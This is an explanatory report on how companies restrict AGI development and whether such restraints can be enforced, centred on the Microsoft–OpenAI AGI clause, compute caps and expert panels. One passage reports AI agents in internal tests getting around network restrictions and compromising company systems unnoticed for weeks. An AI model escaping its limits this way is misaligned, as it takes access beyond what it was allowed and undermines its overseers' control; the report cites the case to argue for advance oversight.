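# Corporate restrictions on developing AGI, and whether they can be enforced

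## What a restriction on AGI development is, and what makes it enforceable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have said they intend to build it. Companies have also promised a business partner, a public authority or the world at large that they will not develop AGI, or that they will stop short of it under stated conditions. This report calls such a limit a restraint, whatever its legal form, and calls the company whose work it limits the restrained company. The holder is the person or body that the company owes the restraint to, and that can enforce it or give it up. Giving it up is a waiver, whether or not the holder is paid.

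Such promises drew wide attention in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. On 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments on safety practices. A company that ignores the accord faces no stated consequences, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Whether a promise is more than morally binding depends largely on its legal form and on who can bring a complaint.

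AGI is the hardest of the three technical terms that recur in these promises, because its definitions differ widely. METR's *AGI*, a primer from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in 2023, and on their scale ChatGPT already counted as "Emerging AGI". Other definitions use economic measures rather than ability, such as $100 billion in profits or 10 per cent growth in world GDP.

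A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. That level rises whenever a competitor releases something better, so the wording of a restriction affects which models it covers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that the seven companies that signed the first White House commitments in July 2023 limited those commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this excluded models that only equalled the best of their day.

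Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Developers have made models more capable partly by raising this total, so it is a rough, countable proxy for capability. The total depends on both speed and duration. A cluster that runs at 10¹⁸ operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as does one that runs at half the speed for twice as long. Total compute is easy to confuse with speed. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), for example, describes a cap on Microsoft's models in calculations per second. A cap written that way would let a company train a model of any size, given enough time.

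### Five instruments

The same wording can be highly enforceable or almost unenforceable depending on the instrument that contains it, because instruments differ in who owes the promise to whom.

A covenant is a binding promise in a contract to do something or refrain from it. If one company breaks a covenant, the other company in the contract can sue, but people outside the contract usually cannot. The best-known example is Microsoft's promise to OpenAI not to build its own AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the restriction would last until 2030, but the two companies lifted it in October 2025.

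A licence is permission to use technology that belongs to someone else, and the owner can attach conditions. A condition that allows some purposes and rules out others is called a field-of-use limit. For example, OpenAI's services agreement forbids business customers to use its models' output to develop competing AI models, subject to a "Permitted Exception". Such a limit covers only the licensed technology and binds only those who accept the licence, so a customer that trains its model on other data does not break it. The owner can also relax the terms for later versions, as Meta did with its Llama models. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences barred the use of the models' output to train other AI models, but from Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allows it with attribution.

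A company can also bind itself through its own charter (the founding document it files with the state) or by giving a trust some power over it. The duty then falls on the company's directors, and enforcement is left mostly to insiders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The software developer Simon Willison found that benefit in its incorporation papers and quotes it as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" (Willison, 2026). Someone arguing for restraint in the boardroom might cite the word "responsibly", but the purpose calls for development, and it would be odd to read a ban into it. Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to that mission.

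An undertaking is a commitment to a public authority, usually in return for the authority's consent or its agreement not to sue. OpenAI gave several when it restructured in 2025, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which has two signatures, sets them out in numbered clauses. The Attorney General is a public officer with no product to protect and can go to court to enforce them.

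A published promise is made to everyone, so it is unclear whether anyone can enforce it. Most of the safety frameworks that AI developers publish are promises of this kind. A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these frameworks as "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a set capability (the trigger), the developer takes a set action. However, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm's note on the 2023 White House commitments, argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can enforce those commitments.

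The OpenAI Charter is a published promise, not a corporate charter. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI has since promised the California Attorney General that its for-profit arm will publish the Charter on its website. That promise makes publication enforceable, and perhaps a little more, since the clause also describes the Charter as the principles the company "will use".

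| Instrument | Who owes it to whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract between companies | One company to another | Microsoft was not to develop its own AGI until 2030, The Decoder reported |
| Licence | The user of a technology to its owner | OpenAI's customers may not use its output to develop competing models |
| Charter or trust | Directors to their own company and its purpose | Anthropic's stated purpose, which Willison quotes, is to develop advanced AI "responsibly" |
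| Undertaking | A company to a public authority | OpenAI assured the California Attorney General that its safety committee can halt a release |
| Published promise | A company to the public at large | OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project close to AGI |

### Developing a model, and everything that comes after

A developer trains a model, tests it, perhaps uses it internally, and then releases or sells it. A limit on development applies at or before training, while limits on release, sale or use apply once the model exists. Many promises that sound like limits on developing AGI only limit its release, sale or use.

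The first duty in the 2023 White House commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, was to ensure that products are safe before public release, and a company could honour that while training whatever it liked. The commitments that twenty companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their pledge "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds. The word "develop" makes this a development limit, at least on paper, but eight of the twenty had not published the frameworks that were supposed to contain those thresholds. Anthropic's first safety framework also committed the company to pause both development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's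 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Some texts leave it unclear whether they restrict development or only release. OpenAI's undertakings to the California Attorney General give its safety committee oversight of "model development and deployment", but the strongest power they spell out is to halt a release. A lawyer for the public would argue that "model development" covers a training run, while OpenAI's lawyer would point to the power to halt a release.

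The gap matters because a model can do harm, or greatly benefit its owner, without going on sale. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. A ban on release would not have covered those tests. METR also notes that systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research, so a company could keep its best model in-house and use it to build the next one.

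Release limits still help, because a company that cannot sell a model has less reason to pay for it, and a product launch is public, unlike a training run. But a drafter who wants to stop AGI from existing needs a limit that expressly covers development. One workable form is a cap on training compute, which a licence can include. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October, Microsoft may pursue AGI independently, but if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone declares AGI, its models must stay under compute thresholds. OpenAI described those thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so Microsoft still had a lot of room.

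### Five questions for any restraint

Whatever the instrument, the same questions decide whether a restraint would hold:

1. Does the text define the forbidden step?
2. Is the restraint lawful?
3. Who holds it, and can they waive it?
4. Would anyone notice a breach?
5. Could a court act in time?

A single weakness can make a restriction unenforceable. Even a precise covenant is of little use if nobody can see what the restricted company is doing, or if the party entitled to enforce it can see everything but would rather be paid to ignore violations.

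A short agreement between two AI companies might contain this hypothetical clause, requested by Company A: "Company B shall not develop AGI before 2030." The clause fails or leaves a gap on every count, although it looks strict.

**The forbidden step.** AGI has no agreed definition, so whether B has breached the clause depends on which definition applies. On the DeepMind scale, B might have been in breach the day it signed. If the parties meant $100 billion in profits, a figure that Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, B could build an extremely capable system and still comply as long as its profits fell short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the same system can be AGI on one test and not on another. Adding "human-level" to the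 clause would not solve the problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much to serve as a yardstick, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or budget of resources for the comparison.

The other words are also ambiguous. "Develop" might mean research, a training run, or only a finished system. If B starts training in October 2029 and finishes in February 2030, it is unclear whether B has developed AGI before 2030. The word also leaves open whether B can fund a partner to do the work, or buy a company that has already done it. A drafter would need to settle these questions and name someone to decide whether B has breached the restriction.

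**Lawfulness.** If A and B compete, this is a promise by one rival to another to stay out of a market for years, and courts applying competition law are suspicious of such promises. An American court might apply the rule of reason, which weighs a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. It might also condemn the promise without much weighing, because the promise is not part of a wider bargain. The clause would be easier to defend in a licence that gave B valuable technology from A and stated why the limit was needed and why it ran until 2030. Even outside competition law, B could argue that it received nothing in exchange, since courts in common-law countries do not generally enforce a promise given for nothing.

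The invented clause names only B, so it doesn't say who holds the promise. Presumably A does, in which case A can also waive it, and the public has no say even if the promise was made for safety. OpenAI released Microsoft from its restriction as part of a larger renegotiation. An undertaking can be harder to end. The one between OpenAI and the California Attorney General ends only if both consent in writing. If B had only posted the clause on its website, B could edit it. Anthropic put four versions of its safety framework into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, according to its own list. Frequent revisions can be routine and made in good faith, but they mean that the author sets the terms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes frontier developers' commitments because companies revise them unilaterally and the people affected cannot contest the result. The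 invented clause needs a named holder and a rule for waiver, perhaps one that requires the consent of somebody with no commercial stake.

**Noticing a breach.** B has no duty to report anything to A or to let A inspect its work. Training happens inside data centres, and from outside, a large run for a forbidden model may look much like one for a permitted model. Even insiders can miss things. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in the OpenAI incident, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. The parallel is loose, because that was misbehaviour by software rather than a breach of contract, but those engineers had far better access than any contracting partner would. A usable clause would oblige B to log and disclose its training compute and to admit an auditor. The idea is no longer far-fetched, since Anthropic and OpenAI both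 committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access.

**A court that can act in time.** Suppose A learns in 2028 that B is months from finishing. The invented clause names no court, governing law or remedy. The undertakings to the California Attorney General do send disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which avoids an argument about where to sue. Money would compensate A for lost business, if A could prove the loss, but the AGI would still exist. A needs an injunction, a court order to stop, before the training run ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that where a decision cannot be reversed, control is meaningful only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. The invented clause would therefore need to restrict an event earlier than AGI itself, such as the start of any training run above a stated number of FLOP, so that A can show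 the judge a breach while the run can still be stopped.

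## Defining the forbidden step and choosing who decides it has been reached

A restriction on AGI can depend on what a system can do, how much money it makes, how much compute was used to train it, or a ruling by named people. OpenAI and Microsoft used all four triggers at some point between 2019 and 2026, so their contracts are a useful record of how these work in practice.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can manipulate it | How it ages |
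|---|---|---|---|
| Capability definition | Performance against people on some range of work | Whoever picks the tasks and the people to compare with | The words stay the same while ideas of what counts as AGI shift |
| Money threshold | Profit, or the capacity to earn it | The company, through prices, spending and forecasts | Inflation and a growing market make a fixed sum easier to reach |
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | The company, by moving work outside the count | Better methods fit more capability under the same cap |
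| Ruling by named people | Those people's judgement | Whoever appoints them and supplies their evidence | Members leave, and their successors may disagree with them |

In most of these clauses, AGI was the event that would end some of Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft from a late one. By contrast, a company that has promised not to build AGI never wants anyone to find that it has, so wording that works tolerably in a licence can fail badly when it is used to ban development.

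### The 2019 definition, with OpenAI's board as judge

Microsoft and OpenAI's 36-page contract of 2019 became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The OpenAI Charter uses almost the same words but refers to "systems", a difference that could matter in a legal dispute. The contract requires a single system to outperform people at most work, whereas a collection of specialised systems might satisfy the Charter. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) used a looser description, AI "with the ability to outperform humans", which leaves out both autonomy and economic value.

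Even the full definition is ambiguous. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best in each field. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that it may be impossible to measure performance at real work before the system is in use, and that law or ethics may slow that use.

OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when AGI had arrived. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, the board in 2023 had six members, three of whom worked for OpenAI. Once the board decided that a system was AGI, Microsoft's licence would not cover it. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board such a specific operational question was "unusual" but that he saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about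 its nonprofit mission, since Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict directly with that mission.

Public accounts of the 2019 deal mention no formal way for Microsoft to contest the board's decision. If Microsoft thought the board had declared AGI in bad faith, it would presumably have had to sue. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause at the time because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

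Microsoft had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, and it had some informal influence over who sat on the OpenAI board that could make one. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, and he returned within days with a new board. Messages that GeekWire found in court filings show Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, commenting on candidates for the new board, although Microsoft had no seat on it. Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about one candidate. The messages concerned Altman's return, not the AGI clause.

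If a clause leaves the decision to "the board", the people who make it can change in a weekend. OpenAI's *Our structure* now lists eleven directors of the nonprofit, and only two of them, Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, were among the six in 2023. The 2023 version of that page assigned the board to decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, but the current version doesn't mention this role.

### "Sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion test

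When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI added a second test, "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to, even if it had not yet earned them. The board still made the decision, but Microsoft had to approve its method, so Microsoft could object before a declaration instead of suing after one.

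Press accounts disagree about how the test worked. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an addition to the work-based definition, so a system would have to meet both conditions. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing*, which relies on Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft loses rights to new technology at contractual AGI or at $100 billion in cumulative investor profits. On that account either condition is enough, and the profits must actually be earned. The accounts may describe different clauses. The difference matters because a brilliant system that loses money would count as AGI only under the second account. Under that account, a very profitable chatbot could also end Microsoft's rights without being AGI.

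The figure has also changed. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) traces Microsoft's share of the target to its planning documents from early 2023, and The Decoder reports that the figure was higher by the time the companies were negotiating OpenAI's restructuring. The limit on investors' returns had been generous from the start. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining".

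Accountants can measure profit, but it depends on prices, spending and competitors as well as on what a model can do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was operating at a loss and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so a test based on actual profits could lag years behind the technology. The problem is worse in a ban, because a restricted company could reinvest everything it earned and stay under the threshold indefinitely. A test based on the capacity to earn avoids that loophole but relies on a forecast, which both sides can skew.

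### The expert panel of October 2025

Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This gave Microsoft an outside check in place of its earlier say over method. However, OpenAI's announcement brings in the panel only "once AGI is declared by OpenAI" and gives Microsoft no right to refer a system to it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. Four months later, a joint statement with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2026) said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but did not quote the definition.

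The announcement also ties different terms to different events. Microsoft's revenue share was to last until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or 2030, whichever came first. But the compute thresholds on models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology applied "prior to AGI being declared". If the contract itself follows that wording, the thresholds could lapse when OpenAI declared AGI, before the panel had met. A drafter should use the same event for every term.

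The two chief executives' views of AGI matched their companies' interests. The Decoder reports that Altman suggested AGI was within sight, while Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test was 10 per cent annual growth in world GDP. One compromise they discussed would have replaced AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant trigger.

An unpublished OpenAI paper defining "Five Levels of AGI" complicated these talks. *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, a post on the trade blog TMCnet, describes the paper as reportedly central to the negotiations. A contract needs a yes-or-no test, and a five-level scale doesn't provide one unless the parties agree which level counts. Had OpenAI published the paper, Microsoft could have cited OpenAI's own scale to dispute any declaration of AGI it considered premature.

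Casual remarks can also cause disputes over whether AGI has been declared. Reuters reports that Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, while the clause was still in force. Nothing in the February 2026 statement suggests that either company treated this as a declaration. A contract can prevent such disputes by requiring written notice, approved by a named body and accompanied by the test results.

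A company bound by a ban has no reason to declare that it has broken its promise, so the holder of that promise must be able to refer a model to the expert panel, and the panel must be able to test the company's unreleased models.

### How the models of late 2026 would score

AI models now prove famous theorems, which would have sounded like AGI to many people in 2019. Whether they count as AGI under the contracts depends heavily on the wording. Current models clearly pass the loosest tests, such as the lowest level of Google DeepMind's scale and the "ability to outperform humans" in OpenAI's court filing, which sets no minimum number of tasks, but fail Nadella's test because the world economy is not growing by 10 per cent a year.

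Experts would disagree about whether a system met the 2019 definition. Mathematics is a tiny part of economically valuable work, so even a famous proof counts for little by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that work a person can do entirely at a computer accounts for 40 per cent of all wages. A system that beat everyone at all of that work would still not outperform humans at *most* work, because jobs such as nursing, building and cooking would make up the other 60 per cent. If the contract covered only computer-based work, the same system would easily meet the definition. One side's expert would say that the parties never meant to include physical work such as plumbing, and the other side's would reply that the contract should have said so. The experts would also disagree about whether the system was "highly autonomous" if people still chose the problems and checked the answers.

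A model would not qualify as "sufficient AGI" if OpenAI had to have already earned the $100 billion. If the capacity to earn it is enough, the dispute is over a business forecast, and economists would be more useful on the panel than computer scientists.

OpenAI executives gave differing accounts of whether AGI had arrived within days of each other. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive put progress towards AGI at 80 per cent and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026.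 If the trigger had still been in force, Microsoft's lawyers could have used the executive's estimate to dispute Brockman's remark about the AGI era.

### Counting the computation

Other industries have learned to write better triggers. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose investors take on the risk of a disaster in return for payments. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. Such bonds have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a specified place. Drug companies similarly tie merger payments to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. No regulator certifies AGI, so the closest equivalent to wind speed is the amount of compute used in training, with the important difference that the restricted company controls that amount.

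A common approximation is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text or other data that it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

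Take a model with 35 billion active parameters and assume that its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow this run. Training the same model on more than about 48 trillion tokens would exceed the cap, so, unlike with the other triggers, an auditor who knew the plan could predict the breach before the run began and check the developer's figures against its records of chips and hours.

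But the cap's effectiveness depends on which computation it counts. The formula covers a single run of ordinary training. It leaves out later training by trial and error, the computation used to produce artificial training data, and the computation a model uses when it answers questions. A company could train a huge model through an affiliate, use that model's output to train a smaller one, and report only the smaller run. A careful clause would count all the computation that contributed to a model, including work by affiliates and contractors and the training of any model that supplied data.

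OpenAI gave no number for the October 2025 thresholds, and its phrase "the size of systems" could refer to the total number of operations or to the size of the computer cluster.

A fixed cap also weakens with time, because developers find ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year, though the true rate is hard to measure and differs between tasks. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, so a cap of 2 × 10²⁵ would stop blocking it after about 18 months. If efficiency only doubled each year, the cap would hold for about 28 months, which still ends before 2030.

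The parties could lower the cap on a schedule, for example to a third of its level each year. This would keep the same capability out of reach if methods improved at the assumed rate, but it would also restrict more and more ordinary models, so few companies would sign it. An annual review by outside experts is more flexible, but the experts would need to see the restrained company's own methods, because a company that has made a private breakthrough can do more under the cap than outsiders realise.

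### When a court would call the term too vague

A court will not enforce a promise if it cannot tell what the promise requires. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, the terms must provide a basis for deciding whether a breach has occurred and for giving a remedy. English courts apply a similar test. In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), the House of Lords refused to enforce a deal for a van on "hire-purchase terms" because such terms varied and the parties had not agreed on which ones would apply. A promise not to develop "AGI" has a similar weakness if the contract does not define the term.

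Judges are reluctant to throw out a commercial bargain, however, especially after the parties have acted on it. They look at the rest of the contract, what the parties wrote to each other and how the industry uses the word. The 2019 definition would probably survive, since a judge could apply it to clear cases, such as deciding that a chess program is not AGI but a system that ran most businesses better than their staff is. For systems in between, the holder generally has to prove the breach, so doubt helps the restrained company, and even a valid clause can be very hard to enforce.

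Litigation has not yet given AGI a settled legal meaning. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that Musk's 2024 complaint alleged GPT-4 had already reached AGI. But when his case came to trial in 2026, the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail, according to The Information. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

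Companies can also sidestep a vague trigger. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI listing on the stock market or reaching AGI. Darth Sahara (2026) reported on a Russian technology site, in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд*, that Amazon then paid its remaining $35 billion ahead of schedule. Altman has said that OpenAI no longer makes deals that end when AGI is reached.

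### Expert determination and good faith

Parties who expect a technical dispute can agree in advance to let an expert settle it. In an expert determination, one party sends the expert a notice with a defined question, both sides submit evidence, and the expert gives an answer that is final under the contract. An arbitrator usually hears a legal dispute much as a judge would, whereas an expert answers a narrower question from professional knowledge. The contract has to specify who appoints the experts, what they may inspect, what test they apply, how they vote and when they must finish. Neither the October 2025 announcement nor the February 2026 statement includes these details for the OpenAI panel.

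Courts interfere with such decisions only on limited grounds, typically fraud, bias or an expert who answered the wrong question. In *Jones v Sherwood* (1992), the English Court of Appeal upheld accountants' figure for a company's sales, although one side said they had made a mistake, because they had done what the contract asked of them. A holder therefore gets a quick and final answer, but is bound by it even if it is wrong. This makes the wording of the question important. Experts asked "Is this AGI?" can supply their own definition. They have much less room to do so if they are asked whether the model completes at least 80 per cent of the tasks in Schedule 2 without human help.

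A drafter could combine a compute threshold with expert review. The restrained company would notify the holder before any training run above, say, 10²⁵ FLOP. Experts would then test the model at fixed stages, and the company could not go on to the next stage without their written clearance. The clause should also specify what happens if the experts miss a deadline. If the run may continue by default, the company benefits from delaying the experts' access to the model.

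When one party decides for itself, as OpenAI's board did under the first contract, the main limit is the duty of good faith, which American law implies in every contract. A party with discretion may consider its own interests, but it cannot decide dishonestly or use its discretion to take away what the other side bargained for. English courts reach a similar result by asking whether the decision was rational. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an employer denied a death benefit to a missing sailor's widow after concluding that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow because the employer had not reached that conclusion rationally on the evidence it had.

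A board could easily defend a declaration of AGI that it made after months of recorded tests and outside advice, even if other experts disagreed. It would have trouble defending one made the day before a large payment fell due, using a definition it had rewritten that week. Wording such as "in its sole discretion" makes a declaration harder to challenge, though it rarely protects outright dishonesty.

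A company that judges its own compliance is more likely to avoid finding out that a model has crossed the threshold than to make a false declaration. If it suspects that a model has crossed the threshold and cancels the tests that would show it, a court could treat the cancellation as evidence of bad faith, but only if the party entitled to enforce the restriction learns of it. It is safer to require named tests at fixed intervals and to make missing a test itself a breach.

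## Binding another company by contract: Microsoft's promise to OpenAI, 2019–2026

Microsoft is the only well-documented case of a company that gave up its right to pursue AGI by contract. Goldman and Kahn report that its deal with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined in March 2024 to lead Microsoft's consumer AI unit, told them that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

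Reports differ slightly on when the ban was due to end. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it would last "until 2030", while Briefly's *OpenAI used to prevent Microsoft pursuing AGI*, quoting Business Insider, reported "through 2030". The two phrases can differ by a year, so a contract should give the exact date. The companies lifted the ban on 28 October 2025, at least four years early on either reading.

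### What each side wanted

OpenAI needed computing power and did not want to become a product company to pay for it. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to GeekWire, Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion, and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology.

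The term "pre-AGI" was an early sign of a clause that the companies later fought over. If OpenAI's board declared AGI, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to anything OpenAI developed afterwards, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The Decoder says the clause was originally meant to prevent a profit-driven company from having sole control of world-changing technology.

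Unlike the access clause, which limited what Microsoft could get from OpenAI, the ban limited what Microsoft could make for itself. OpenAI gave no reason for the ban in its announcements, but it presumably wanted to protect itself. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and far more money, so it would have been a dangerous competitor.

Together the two clauses could have left Microsoft with no AGI. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2028, Microsoft would have kept the older models but lost the new ones, and it could not have started building a replacement until the ban ended in 2030 or 2031.

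Microsoft accepted these terms because it was worried about Google. In a June 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he compared the two companies' ability to train models. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected most of the money to come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

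The ban probably made little difference to Microsoft at first, because the company lacked the hardware to compete with OpenAI while also supplying it. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so the investment took scarce computing away from its own AI teams, GeekWire reports. But in April 2022, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the operating system of its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the better business.

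### How wide the ban was and when it began

Goldman and Kahn, like The Decoder, describe a ban on Microsoft doing any AGI work of its own. TechRepublic describes a narrower ban, which stopped Microsoft from developing AGI "using OpenAI's research". Under the narrower version, a Microsoft team using only its own data and methods could have built AGI at any time.

The wide version fits the evidence better. In October 2025 OpenAI listed the terms that had changed. One was that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", and a separate item covered models built on OpenAI's intellectual property. If Microsoft had always been free to start from scratch, the first item would have changed nothing. TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, relaying his interview with Business Insider, also reports that the agreement barred Microsoft from independently pursuing AGI. Suleyman has some interest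 in saying this, since a contractual ban is a flattering explanation for why Microsoft's own models lagged. The contract may also have contained both a general ban and a separate condition on the use of OpenAI's research, with each outlet describing one of them.

In practice, the narrow version might have been almost as restrictive. Microsoft's staff had worked with OpenAI's technology for years, so OpenAI could have claimed that any strong Microsoft model drew on it. To rebut this claim, Microsoft would have needed a team with no access to OpenAI's material and the records to prove it. A drafter who wants only the narrow limit should describe such a team in the contract and say which side must prove where an idea came from.

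The starting date is harder to establish. The Executive Brief's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft was “set free” from OpenAI six months ago* attributes both the ban and the cap to the "original deal", which suggests 2019. But that article summarises one by VentureBeat, which draws on Fortune and Axios, and Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article mentions only a "landmark deal" and gives no year. Microsoft also made large new investments in 2021 and 2023, either of which could have introduced the restriction. The 2019 contract is now public, but *The Verge*'s short notice of it, mirrored as *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, covers the definition of AGI and not the ban. These accounts establish only that both limits applied by March 2024, when Suleyman arrived and ran into them. The 2019 contract, which is 36 pages long, is the first place to check for the exact date.

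The cap was presumably a limit on total training compute, since it restricted how large a model Microsoft could train. Goldman and Kahn give its unit as FLOPS, which measures computing speed, and The Executive Brief repeats this. A contract that used that unit would limit how fast Microsoft could compute rather than how much compute it could use to train a model.

### What Microsoft built while the ban applied

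Nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI accused Microsoft of breaking the ban. The reported complaints came from Microsoft. According to The Decoder, Suleyman complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and OpenAI's selective sharing of information made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand techniques such as "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps.

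Microsoft did build its own models in this period. It began with cheaper ones, including the Phi family, after the failure of OpenAI's "Arrakis", a model meant to cut the cost of products such as the Bing chatbot. In March 2024 it hired Suleyman and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection, and paid $650 million for the rights to Inflection's intellectual property. The Information reported soon afterwards that he was overseeing MAI-1, a model with roughly 500 billion parameters, large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters.

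Whether MAI-1 stayed under the cap depends on figures that neither company has announced. Suppose Microsoft trained it on 10 trillion tokens. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the usual approximation gives:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the model used only a tenth of its parameters at a time, the total would fall to 3 × 10²⁴. A cap of 10²⁵ would forbid the first run and allow the second, although both models have the same number of parameters. OpenAI therefore could not have checked compliance from a parameter count in the press and would have needed Microsoft's training records.

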